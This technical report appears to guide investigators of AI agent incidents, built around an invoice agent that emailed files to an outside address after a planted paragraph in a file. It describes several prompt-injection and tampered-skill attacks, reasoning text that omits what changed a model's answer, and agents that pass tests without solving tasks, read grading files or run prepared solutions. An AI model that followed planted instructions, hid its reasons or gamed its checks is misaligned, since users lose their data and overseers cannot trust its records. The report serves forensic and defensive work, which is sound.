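The denied call appears in spans 45 and 46. It has no execute_tool span because the tool never ran. The conventions have no "check_call" operation, so the company added its own. Without spans 46 and 48, the trace would show the model writing two mail calls and the harness running one, and an investigator would have to guess what happened to the other.

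The run contains two retries with different causes. In span 47, the model responded to the denial by writing a new call with a reason added, and the harness gave it a new identifier, call_43. Spans 50 and 51 both belong to call_43; the connection broke, and the client sent the request again. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lists July changes that require a client that loses a request this way to send it as a new request with a new identifier. Someone with only the request numbers could easily read 57 and 58 as two decisions by the agent to send the invoices, but the call identifier shows that there was only one.

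The trace can't show whether the outside address received one email or two. The mail service may have acted on request 57 before the connection broke, and the client could not detect that. Only the service's log or the recipient's mailbox can show which happened.

The planted paragraph is in the result of call_20, the file read in span 23, and is carried from there into the input messages of spans 45 and 47. If the company saved those messages, an investigator can read the paragraph and see that the mail call followed it. The reason the model gave in call_43, perhaps "supplier verification", might repeat the attacker's wording. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the company would have the same tree of spans, but without the paragraph, the recipient or the reason.

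## What can be recorded of the model's reasoning?

The model wrote its first mail call in span 45 of the invoice trace. The company wants a record of the model's reasoning to learn how it came to use the outside address, but "reasoning" can mean several different things.

A model produces each token by doing arithmetic on its internal numbers, and ordinary logs don't record this computation. The reasoning text can influence the result because the model takes it as input when it continues, but it isn't a transcript of the computation. A provider may withhold this text and return a summary, which another model may have written, or an encrypted block that the customer can't read. A field labelled "thinking" in a company's log usually holds a summary, an encrypted block or nothing.

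### What providers return

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning text, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no display setting now returns the raw text. By default, most current Claude models return an empty text field with a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes.

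In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in his own session logs and finding a 600-character signature but no text. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer may not work either, because on several current models Anthropic may refuse the request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning through its API, and it includes a summary only if the developer asks for one. Some customers have to verify their organisation first. Gemini works similarly, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Each reasoning step always has an encrypted signature and may have a summary, but summaries are off by default.

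| Provider | Returned by default | Returned on request | Reason given for withholding the raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most current models | Encrypted reasoning with an empty text field | Summary | Preventing misuse |
| OpenAI | Count of reasoning tokens, plus encrypted reasoning if OpenAI isn't storing the response | Summary | User experience, competitive advantage and monitoring (2024) |
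| Google, Gemini | Encrypted reasoning and a token count | Summary | None in *Gemini thinking* |

The reasons in the table come from *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), in which OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning text without training the model to make it look acceptable, and it did not want to show users such text directly. Its current documentation also mentions distillation (training one model on another's output), but as a reason for discarding encrypted reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to another organisation or model family, not as a reason for hiding the text.

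The token counts at least show how much the model wrote before answering. In Google's sample response, the model used 297 tokens for reasoning and 171 for its answer.

### Blank fields and progress notes

A reasoning field can be empty for several reasons. The developer may have left the display setting at its default, or the provider may have withheld a passage for safety reasons. If a developer switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's API silently disables thinking for that request. A Claude model may also skip reasoning on a simple task and return no reasoning block. An investigator therefore needs both the request's settings and the response to work out why reasoning is missing.

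Some summaries may be missing even when they are enabled. Google warns that a reasoning step may contain only a signature if the model did too little reasoning to summarise. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied that its o3 model sometimes left out summaries, particularly when the request included tools. OpenAI has since replaced o3, but a company can easily test its own agent for the same problem.

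Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, telling the person watching the agent what it has found and what it will do next. Anthropic returns these updates in the same kind of block as reasoning, and when a developer requests summaries, nothing in the response distinguishes the two. A line such as "All invoices read; sending the email now" might be a progress update, and an investigator who mistook it for the model's private reasoning would give it too much weight.

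### What providers keep

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its main interface for agents, the Responses API, also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Conversations that a customer saves as separate objects remain until the customer deletes them.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep API prompts and outputs by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30 days of retention. If its safety systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, however, Anthropic automatically deletes data within 30 days, so a customer should check which policy its contract follows. For Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, any retained data stays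 in Amazon's environment.

Google's server can manage a Gemini conversation's history, including the encrypted reasoning, so the customer doesn't have to send it back. *Gemini thinking* gives no retention period for that history.

It is unclear from the words "prompts" and "responses" whether a provider also keeps the raw reasoning text. A company that expects to need that text for an investigation should ask the provider before an incident occurs, because a copy kept for only 30 days may be gone by the time anyone discovers the incident.

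In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't retain prompts or responses after processing a request. It returns encrypted reasoning to customers with this arrangement, so the customer may hold the only lasting copy and be unable to read it.

The encrypted copy of the reasoning in each signature may still be worth saving. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature when a customer sends it back with the next request, so Anthropic could technically recover the text while it holds the key, though it might not do so for a customer's investigation. A company that wants to keep that option should store each block exactly as it arrived. Logging code that selects only blocks of type "thinking" would drop the separate "redacted_thinking" blocks, which contain passages that Anthropic has withheld for safety reasons.

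### The deployer's log and the developer's log

The company that developed a model can log the model's raw reasoning text. METR could read such text after the July attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI itself ran the agents involved. An ordinary OpenAI customer investigating its own agent would have had at most summaries of the reasoning.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a log loses without the reasoning. An agent had to find invented references in a bibliography of 27 entries. One of its commands printed lines 80 to 360 of the file, and in the thought recorded beside it, the agent wrote that three generic titles looked suspicious and needed a closer look. If the reasoning had been encrypted, the log would have contained only the command. A reader could still work out much of the strategy from the later commands, which looked up titles in an online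 database, but would have to guess why the agent chose those lines.

Encryption can also make the readable record of the context incomplete. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* calls the signature a "save state" from which a Gemini model resumes its reasoning after pausing for a tool result. Recent Claude and OpenAI models can also use reasoning from earlier turns. Part of the input at a late step is then text that the deployer can't read, even if the deployer saved every byte it sent. If the invoice agent noted the planted request in its reasoning after reading the file, that note may have been part of the input to the mail call.

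A company that developed its own model can fully follow guidance on logging reasoning traces, but one that rents a model can save summaries and encrypted blocks, and calling either the model's reasoning trace would be misleading. Guidance for both should specify which material it means, or require providers to make the raw text available to investigators under agreed conditions.

### Open-weight models

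An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that others can run it. A company that runs such a model on its own machines receives every token the model generates, including any reasoning text, and can keep them indefinitely. If the company instead rents the model from a hosting service, it receives only what the host returns.

The operator can also record some of the computation. The numbers that a model calculates while processing text are called activations, and they take up a great deal of space. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes per number:

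80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 MB per token

The 18,694-token request in AWS's sample would produce about 24.5 GB of activations, compared with roughly 75 KB of text. It makes more sense to save the exact tokens and the model version, because an operator can use them to recalculate the activations later, apart from small numerical differences. Researchers can also interpret only some of what activations represent, so for now the text is the more practical record.

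Open weights solve the problem of access. They don't show whether the reasoning text mentions everything that affected the answer.

### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

Researchers usually test this by adding an influence to a prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. There were six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer and a piece of metadata that contained the answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and counted how often its reasoning text acknowledged using the hint:

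mention rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

They also adjusted for answers that would have changed by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on a harder set of questions. Explanations that left out the hint were not generally shorter, and Claude's were longer on average. A long, detailed explanation can therefore still omit what changed the model's answer.

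Reasoning text can also be unfaithful when the question contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments could not be the real basis for a sound comparison. These contradictions occurred at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The test detects only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, so a model with a low rate may still produce incomplete reasoning text.

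Whether a model's reasoning text reveals an influence seems to depend heavily on the type of influence. A model can adopt an answer suggested by a professor without writing anything down, but it can't easily do a long calculation that way. METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, and Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, replaced simple hints with ones that took several steps to use. The models then revealed the hint in their reasoning text far more often, because they needed the text to work through those steps.

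Reasoning text is therefore better evidence about a complicated plan than about a small choice. The coordinator in the Hugging Face attack had to work out how to divide tasks among hundreds of agents. The invoice agent only had to copy an address from a file, which is closer to the simple hints that models often left out of their reasoning.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on questions with short answers, so their percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a current agent with tools. But they show that a model's reasoning text can omit something that changed its answer, and a company would need specific evidence to assume that its own model never does this.

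### Monitors with and without reasoning

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads an agent's records and flags suspected misconduct. Incomplete reasoning text can still help a monitor.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, compared two versions of a GPT-4o monitor at OpenAI. The agent it monitored was a stronger reasoning model, in training on programming tasks, that had found two general ways to pass the tests without solving the task. The monitor caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the agent's actions, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning text. The agent often wrote openly about what it was doing, so the monitor didn't have to work it out from the code.

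*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered more ground, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases not flagged

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it wrongly flags every case it should have passed. One that classifies 90% of each group correctly scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). Monitors that saw reasoning text generally did much better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

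Both comparisons come from OpenAI, which can give its monitors raw reasoning text. A customer's monitor would have to use a model-written summary, which could omit the sentence that would have triggered an alert, so a customer shouldn't expect an improvement from 60% to 95% just by turning summaries on. The customer could measure the difference on its own agent by planting known violations and running the monitor with and without the summaries.

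The benefit may also vary between generations of models. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of its predecessors. This is a good reason not to rely on results from older models, though Astra's reasoning text may still be useful. Customers can't easily check OpenAI's statement because they can't read the raw text. Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning, which raises the separate question of whether monitoring affects the behaviour it records.

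Bühler and colleagues point out that an agent's own record is evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates. Monitors with access to the reasoning should therefore have access to the actions too. If the reasoning describes a harmless plan but the agent emails forty invoices to an outside address, the email is more reliable evidence of what happened.

### What reasoning could settle about the invoice email

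Suppose the company had turned summaries on and logged the one that came before the first mail call. The summary might resemble one of these:

| Content of the summary | What it suggests | What the company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The user has now asked for the invoices to go outside | The user's second message led to the email | The message itself |
| An invoice asks for copies to be sent for verification | The planted paragraph led to the email | The file as the model received it, and a rerun without the paragraph |
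| The contact address on the invoice belongs to the colleague | The model confused two addresses | The full context, to rule out a planted request |
| The files are ready, so the next step is to send the email | Very little | All of the above |

The first two summaries would save the investigator a lot of time by showing where to look. The third would be especially useful, since a model's error leaves no distinctive text in the context. But the summary can't establish whether the user had the authority to send the invoices outside the company, or whether the mail service delivered them.

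A summary that doesn't mention the planted paragraph is weak evidence that the paragraph had no effect. Suppose the investigator starts with a 50% belief that the paragraph caused the email. Suppose also that the model would mention the paragraph 25% of the time if it was the cause, and never if it wasn't. After finding no mention, the investigator's belief should be:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

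The silence has barely changed the estimate. If the model mentioned such causes 90% of the time, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 9%. The 25% figure comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result on multiple-choice questions, and the invoice agent's real rate may be different. The company would need to know that rate before drawing conclusions from silence.

Even if all the reasoning is encrypted, the company can read the business reason in the second mail call, because the reason is an ordinary tool argument. But the model wrote it to satisfy the hook, so it may be a justification for an email the model was already trying to send.

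Rerunning the step without the planted paragraph would be a better test of cause, but encrypted reasoning makes this harder. When a customer sends reasoning blocks back to a recent Claude model, Anthropic checks that the earlier conversation hasn't changed. If an investigator edits the invoice's text, every later reasoning block fails the check, and the API may reject the request. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops the reasoning that follows an edited tool result and can report that it has done so. The rerun would then lack the later reasoning as well as the planted paragraph.

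The investigator can avoid this by rerunning the whole task from the beginning, with a clean copy of the invoice and a mail tool that only simulates sending. Many current Claude models also reject changes to temperature, a setting that controls randomness, so the investigator needs several runs with the paragraph and several without it. If the agent tried to email the outside address in 17 of 20 runs with the paragraph and in one of 20 without it, the company would have strong evidence that the paragraph causes this behaviour, even without reading any of the model's reasoning.

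## How is a tool call matched to the system events it caused?

A single entry in an agent's own log can correspond to many system events. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs a script called sync_cache.sh, following instructions in a tampered skill. The agent's log shows one successful command. The system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) show that the script opened the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other machines, and connected to an outside host. The script then ran the harmless check that the task called for. One entry can also cover many events when the call is ordinary. In one of Bühler and colleagues' runs, a single recorded action connected to the Crossref database 35 times to look up seven titles.

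An investigator who has both logs still has to decide which system events belong to which tool call, a task known as correlation. This may be easy if the machine runs only one agent, but if it runs several, a mistake could blame one agent for what another did. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) argues that such a mistake can do more damage than recording the link as unknown.

### Passing an identifier with the request

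Matching is most reliable when the harness sends an identifier with each request, such as the traceparent value in an MCP call, and every system that handles the request logs that identifier. An investigator can then join the logs by searching for it.

The same method works between agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can add the trace's details to a message when one agent sends it and restore them when another receives it. Without this, somebody has to join the logs of every agent the request reached, as in the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, where five agents each write their own log.

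Tracing by identifier stops at the first program that doesn't pass the identifier on. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) points out that instrumenting an agent doesn't automatically instrument the scripts and other programs it starts. A harness can put the identifier in an environment variable, which child programs normally inherit, but most programs won't write that variable to a log. If an agent writes an ordinary file and an unrelated program reads it later, that program receives the contents but not the identifier.

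A cloud service may accept an identifier and still leave it out of its audit record. The request identifier in CloudTrail, for example, comes from the AWS service, and none of the CloudTrail fields described earlier is meant for the caller's trace identifier. A company can partly work around this in two ways:

- AWS services generally return their request identifier in the response. The tool's code can save it next to the tool call's identifier, which links that call to one CloudTrail event.
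- The harness can open a separate role session for each run and put the run's identifier in the session name, which CloudTrail records. This links an event to a run, but the investigator still has to work out which call in the run caused it.

A similar solution works for commands on the agent's own machine. When a harness starts a program, the operating system gives the harness the new process's ID. If the harness logs that ID and the process's start time with the tool call, nobody has to guess which process the call started. The start time is necessary because operating systems reuse process IDs.

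All of these solutions require changes to the harness or the tools. A company that can't make those changes has to infer from outside which tool call caused which system events.

### AgentSight's method

AgentSight, the system developed by Zheng and colleagues, infers these links without any change to the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs in the kernel (the core of the operating system). It works as follows:

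1. **Read the model traffic.** A harness normally encrypts its requests with a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's functions for sending and receiving data, where it can copy the text before encryption or after decryption. A separate program reassembles responses that arrive in pieces.
2. **Follow the processes.** AgentSight records when a process creates another or loads a new program, and builds a family tree that starts with the agent. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside this tree.
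3. **Record their actions.** Further probes report when these processes open files, make network connections or run programs.
4. **Compare the times.** AgentSight links a model response to actions that follow it within a window of 100–500 milliseconds.
5. **Compare the arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the arguments of later system calls.
6. **Interpret the result.** A second language model reads the combined trace and reports whether the agent's actions look suspicious, with a confidence score.

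The probes copy only what the harness sends and receives, so any model reasoning the provider has encrypted stays encrypted. They also have to fit the encryption library the harness uses. *AgentLoupe*, which reads traffic the same way, notes that a different agent may need a probe at a different function.

In the test where a planted web page led a coding agent to send out the machine's list of user accounts, AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which an investigator could read in a few minutes. The merged trace ran from the agent's request for the web page to the outgoing connection, and the second model gave it a high attack score. But Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 521 events AgentSight linked to the wrong response, or whether it discarded any that mattered.

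Zheng and colleagues tested only two other cases: a research agent that kept repeating a failed web search, and six coding agents that delayed one another by locking files. These cases show that the method can produce useful traces, but without an error rate they don't support the paper's claim that its signals definitively establish cause.

### How many unrelated events fall in the window?

Time alone is a poor guide on a busy machine. Suppose 40 agents share a server, and one of them has just received a response containing a tool call. If each of the other 39 makes five file operations a second, the expected number of unrelated operations in the window is:

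39 × 5 × 0.5 ≈ 98 for a window of 0.5 seconds

39 × 5 × 0.1 ≈ 20 for a window of 0.1 seconds

If the tool call caused four file operations within half a second, only about 4% of the operations in the longer window would belong to it. A shorter window includes fewer unrelated events but misses more of the events the call caused. A script that runs for 30 seconds does nearly all its work after both windows have closed.

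The table shows how many unrelated operations remain when a matcher also uses process ancestry or arguments.

| Evidence used with the time window | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 20 |
| Ancestry, with each agent in its own process | 0 | 0 |
| Ancestry, with five agents in each process | 10 | 2 |
| Ancestry, with all 40 agents in one process | 98 | 20 |
| A file name that appears in 1 of every 1,000 operations | 0.1 | 0.02 |
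| A file name that appears in 1 of every 5 operations | 20 | 4 |

Filtering by process ancestry removes every unrelated event if each agent has its own process tree, but none if a single server process runs all the agents. It also can't separate one agent's calls from each other when the same process carries them out. In the invoice trace, the model requested forty file reads in one response, and the harness ran them all in its own process. The arguments are enough to match these calls to their events, because each call names a different file.

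Argument matching works badly for names that many agents use, such as that of a shared settings file. It also fails when the call doesn't contain the name. The call that ran sync_cache.sh contained the name of neither the SSH key nor the outside host. A matcher could use the arguments to link the call to the script, and then use process ancestry to link the script to the program that opened the key. But if the script had used a service that was already running to send the file, the connection would have come from a process outside the agent's tree, and neither method would have linked it to the call.

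For the invoice email, kernel events show a connection from the harness to the mail service, but not the recipient. A probe on the encryption library could capture the recipient if the operator set it to keep mail traffic as well as model traffic. Otherwise the company has to match the tool call to the mail service's record by recipient, account and time. The two machines' clocks may differ. If the mail service's clock is two seconds ahead, a half-second matching window will exclude the correct record.

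### When a matcher should give no answer

Wong and Chen's system, ExecWeave, has an optional matcher that links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate. The search begins when the agent's log records the command. It ends after three seconds by default, or earlier if the call finishes or the log records another command. A process is a candidate if its program name or arguments fit the command. If K(s) is the set of candidates for command s, the rule is:

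match(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no match otherwise

When there are two possible matches, ExecWeave doesn't choose the one closer in time. Wong and Chen tested a version that did, and it produced false links.

The rule can still pick the wrong process if the true one is missing from the record. Suppose two agents each run a Python script at about the same time, and the monitor misses the first agent's process. Only the second agent's process is in the record, so ExecWeave links it to the first agent's command. Wong and Chen call this false uniqueness, and they reproduced it by leaving the true process out of their test data.

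Monitors that take periodic snapshots often miss short processes. ExecWeave's portable monitor works this way, and Wong and Chen measured how often it detected a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds. It detected the process in 18 of 30 trials when it took snapshots every 20 milliseconds, but never when it took them every 500 milliseconds. At the longer interval, it detected a process lasting about 260 milliseconds in only 13 of 30 trials. Monitors that record each process as it starts, as AgentSight does, avoid this gap.

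Wong and Chen tested the matcher on artificial events, and a simpler rule that compared only program paths did equally well. Their tests support giving no answer when the evidence is ambiguous, but don't show how often the matcher is right on a real server.

### Effects that pass through files

Some effects occur long after the tool call. In the scheduled-task attack from *AgentLoupe*, the connection to the attacker opened an hour after the agent installed the task. The system's scheduler, which ran the task, isn't a descendant of the agent, and an hour is far outside any useful matching window.

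AgentLoupe instead has the kernel carry a label from one object to the next. It creates a label when it captures a prompt, and child processes inherit it. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs it. Network connections can pass labels on in a similar way. In the scheduled-task test, the label passed from the agent to the script it wrote, then to the process that ran the script, and finally to the outgoing connection.

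In a second test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran the command in it. AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label and records how it relates to the earlier label, so an investigator can trace the connection between the two sessions without treating them as one.

Cui and colleagues' system, Agent-Warden, follows processes and files in much the same way but doesn't read prompts. In their test, an agent's script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script started a program that read it. Agent-Warden kept track of the file because it attaches the label to the kernel's record of the file rather than its name. They ran the test 30 times with each of two versions on two types of processor, and recovered the whole chain every time. Because they designed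 the chain themselves, the test shows that Agent-Warden applies its rules consistently, but not that it would find the right links in unfamiliar work.

Labels can also spread too far. If an agent writes one line to a shared log file, every program that later reads the file could receive the agent's label. Agent-Warden also passes a label from a child process to its parent when the child exits, even if the parent never used the child's output. This keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the agent, but it can create false links.

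Agent-Warden misses other links because it doesn't follow some ways of reading and writing files, such as mapping a file directly into memory. Its file labels disappear when the machine restarts, and may disappear earlier if memory runs short. *AgentLoupe* reports only two case studies and no rates of false or missed links. In its scheduled-task test, all five exchanges with the model belonged to one labelled chain, so an investigator would need other details to find the tool call that installed the task.

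### What AgentSpy found in runs that passed their tests

AgentSpy, Bühler and colleagues' monitoring system, avoids part of the matching problem by running each agent in its own small virtual machine. It records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process the agent starts. Recording begins after the machine is ready and stops before AgentSpy collects the results, so setup steps such as installing software for the task aren't recorded as the agent's actions.

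AgentSpy summarises each run as a star graph. The centre represents the whole run, and the nodes around it represent the commands, files and hosts that the agent used. Each edge shows how many times the agent used each one. The graph leaves out which process performed an action and when. Leaving these out makes two runs easy to compare, but it also means the graph can't show which tool call led to a particular network connection.

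To compare runs, AgentSpy calculates each resource's share of the total for its type. For hosts, if p(r) and q(r) are the shares of host r in two runs, their similarity is:

sum of min(p(r), q(r)) over all hosts / sum of max(p(r), q(r)) over all hosts

If one run connects to Crossref 10 times and to another database twice, and a second run connects to them 20 times and four times, each database has the same share of the connections in both runs. The similarity is therefore 1. AgentSpy compares commands and files in the same way and averages the three results.

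Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of one task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they chose the other task for how different its instructions were.

They then looked at tasks where all three of a model's runs had passed. There were 88 such combinations of task and model. Two of the researchers examined AgentSpy's reports and flagged a combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour in question:

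| Finding | Combinations | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
| Unrelated activity that included reading the grading files | 6 | 7% |
| Result reached without the guidance supplied for the task | 15 | 17% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash read the grading files in six of its 27 combinations (22%), and the other two models did so in none of the remaining 61. In two cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the benchmark's prepared solution instead of working out the answer.

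The two researchers disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations, but what counts as "unrelated" still depends on how strictly one reads the task. They flagged one agent for searching the web while checking a bibliography because the task didn't ask for a web search. A user might well consider that search part of the job, though reading the grading files is harder to defend.

AgentSpy can also apply fixed rules to system calls, such as a rule against reading private keys. Bühler and colleagues tested such rules on 25 runs with planted instructions and 25 without. Agents carried out the planted instructions in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14 of these with no false alarms. In the other four, the agent added an attacker's address to a code repository's settings but sent nothing there. Changing those settings can be a normal part of a coding task, so a general rule against it would cause false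 alarms.

### Representing a run as a graph

Security investigators already use provenance graphs to trace attacks. *Minos* (2026) describes how the kernel's audit records supply these graphs' nodes, such as processes and files, and their edges, such as one process starting another. A graph of an agent's run also needs nodes for prompts, tool calls and results.

Wang and colleagues divide these nodes into artifacts, which have content (such as the text of an invoice), and occurrences, which have an actor and a time (such as the call that read the invoice). They define nine kinds of edge and distinguish edges that software recorded from those that somebody inferred and those that the agent claimed. The table shows four of these kinds of edge in the invoice run, along with a match between two records of the same email.

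| Link in the invoice run | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| call_20 returned the invoice with the planted paragraph | Generate | The harness recorded it |
| The model received that text before writing call_42 | Use | The harness recorded it |
| The recipient in call_42 came from the paragraph | Derive | A comparison of the two texts |
| The paragraph influenced the arguments of call_42 | Depend-on | An inference that a rerun can test |
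| The mail service's record belongs to call_43 | Two records of one event | A shared identifier, or a match on recipient and time |

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph with two layers. One contains lasting parts of the system, such as models, tools and long-term memory, and the other contains what happened in a run, including goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. An investigator starts at a suspicious node, follows the edges back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks, for example, whether the source was trusted and whether the user confirmed the action. For the invoice email, the path would lead back from the mail call to the planted paragraph and forward to the outside recipient.

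Li and colleagues tested their method on four attack scenarios and say it reconstructed them accurately. Their graph leaves out low-level system events, so a company would still have to match a tool call to the processes and connections it caused. They also assume that the collected records are accurate.

Wong and Chen warn that people naturally read a line on a graph from a tool to a process to mean that the tool caused the process. ExecWeave therefore marks these links as inferred and non-causal. It also gives each finding the grade of its weakest supporting link, so one guess among solid records lowers the grade of the whole finding.

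### Why a match in time doesn't prove cause

Wang and colleagues deliberately omit a "happened after" edge from their graph. Each node has a time, but two steps get an edge only if there is other evidence that they are related. Saying that a call caused an event means that the event would not have happened without the call, and a timestamp can't establish that.

Even when time, ancestry and arguments all match, a system event may not have been caused by the tool call. Suppose the harness starts a search indexer that reads every file in the invoice folder once a minute. The indexer is a descendant of the harness, and it may read an invoice just after the model asks for the same one. All three signals match, but the indexer would have read the file anyway.

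The company could test this by repeating the run on an isolated machine with the file-reading call blocked. If the indexer still reads the invoice, the call didn't cause that read. If the harness had logged which process carried out each call, the test would often be unnecessary.

A shared identifier is stronger evidence than a match in time. Wong and Chen treat it as evidence that the tool call and the mail service's record concern the same request, but it doesn't show whether the planted paragraph led the model to make that request.

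## Does recording change what the agent does?

A company that adds hooks, a gateway and kernel probes to its invoice agent changes the system it wants to observe. Apart from chance, a model's output depends on its weights, context and settings, so a recorder can influence the output only by changing one of these. Requiring an explanation in every tool call adds a lot of text to the context, but a probe that only copies traffic adds none. The recorder can also slow down or stop the harness.

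### Delay and timeouts

A harness that saves each log entry before continuing will run more slowly. The table shows what four tests measured. The first three rows come from Zheng and colleagues, Bühler and colleagues, and Nian and colleagues, and the last from *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

| Recorder | What the test timed | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Claude Code on three tasks, three runs each with and without recording | 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% |
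| AgentSpy | 12 combinations of model and task, ten runs each with and without recording | No significant difference (p at least 0.16) |
| Aegis | 1,000 tool calls in a row | Median of 8.3 ms per call, and 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile |
| Wrappers that write a short record at each step of the harness | 20,000 records | Medians of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the step |

These delays are small compared with the time a model takes to respond. At Aegis's median, the invoice agent's 42 calls would take about 0.35 seconds longer in total. AgentSight's figures may not be distinguishable from chance. The 4.9% is 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and in Bühler and colleagues' tests the standard deviation of the running time ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. In eight of their 12 comparisons, the median run was faster with the monitoring tools on, which the tools can't have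 caused.

Checks that call another model take much longer. If a model reviewed each of the invoice agent's calls and took 30 seconds per call, the reviews alone would take 21 minutes, which is more than the 20 minutes Bühler and colleagues gave their agents for a whole task.

The tests measured time and didn't compare success, tool choice or refusals between the two conditions, so these figures don't show that the agents behaved the same way with recording on. The invoice agent could take 90 seconds whether it emailed the colleague or the outside address. A p-value of 0.16 also doesn't show that the delay is zero. Bühler and colleagues calculated that they would have needed between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition to reliably detect the differences they observed, and they had ten.

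A small delay matters most near a time limit. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, allowed each shell command 60 seconds. With a 3.4% overhead, a set of tests that normally takes 59 seconds would take 61. The agent would then receive a timeout error instead of the test results, and might start rewriting code that worked. This example is inferred from how time limits work, and the four timing tests don't show how often it happens.

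The company can measure the logging overhead on its own tasks, raise its time limits to match, and log every timeout so that investigators can identify them. The harness can also queue log entries for another process to save. The agent then doesn't have to wait, but a crash can destroy entries still in the queue. Before the agent sends an email to an outside address, it seems reasonable to wait a few milliseconds for the entry to be saved.

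### Redaction in live traffic

Companies often remove personal details from logs. A gateway can remove them from the copy it saves, which doesn't affect the agent, or from the live request, which changes the model's input.

If the gateway replaces every email address with "[REMOVED]" before the request reaches the model, the invoice agent can't fill in the colleague's address. It might write the placeholder into the recipient field or ask the user for the address. It also can't confuse the colleague's address with the supplier's, so the redaction could prevent the mistake the company is investigating. The gateway could instead give each address its own code and restore the address before the tool runs, but the codes still wouldn't show the model which address belongs to the company.

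These effects also follow from how the loop works, and their size will depend on the task. The simplest remedy is to redact only the saved copy. If privacy rules require the company to redact live requests, it should also redact requests during testing and save the redacted text, because that is what the model received.

### A required reason in each tool call

A company that can't read its model's reasoning may ask the model to explain each tool call. *ToolRegistry* (2025) describes software that can add a field called "toolcall_reason" to every tool. The model has to state why it is calling the tool before it fills in the other arguments, and the software removes the reason before the tool runs.

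The tool therefore works exactly as before, but the model may not, because it writes the arguments after the reason and with the reason in view. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, express this as:

P(reason, arguments | context) = P(reason | context) × P(arguments | context, reason)

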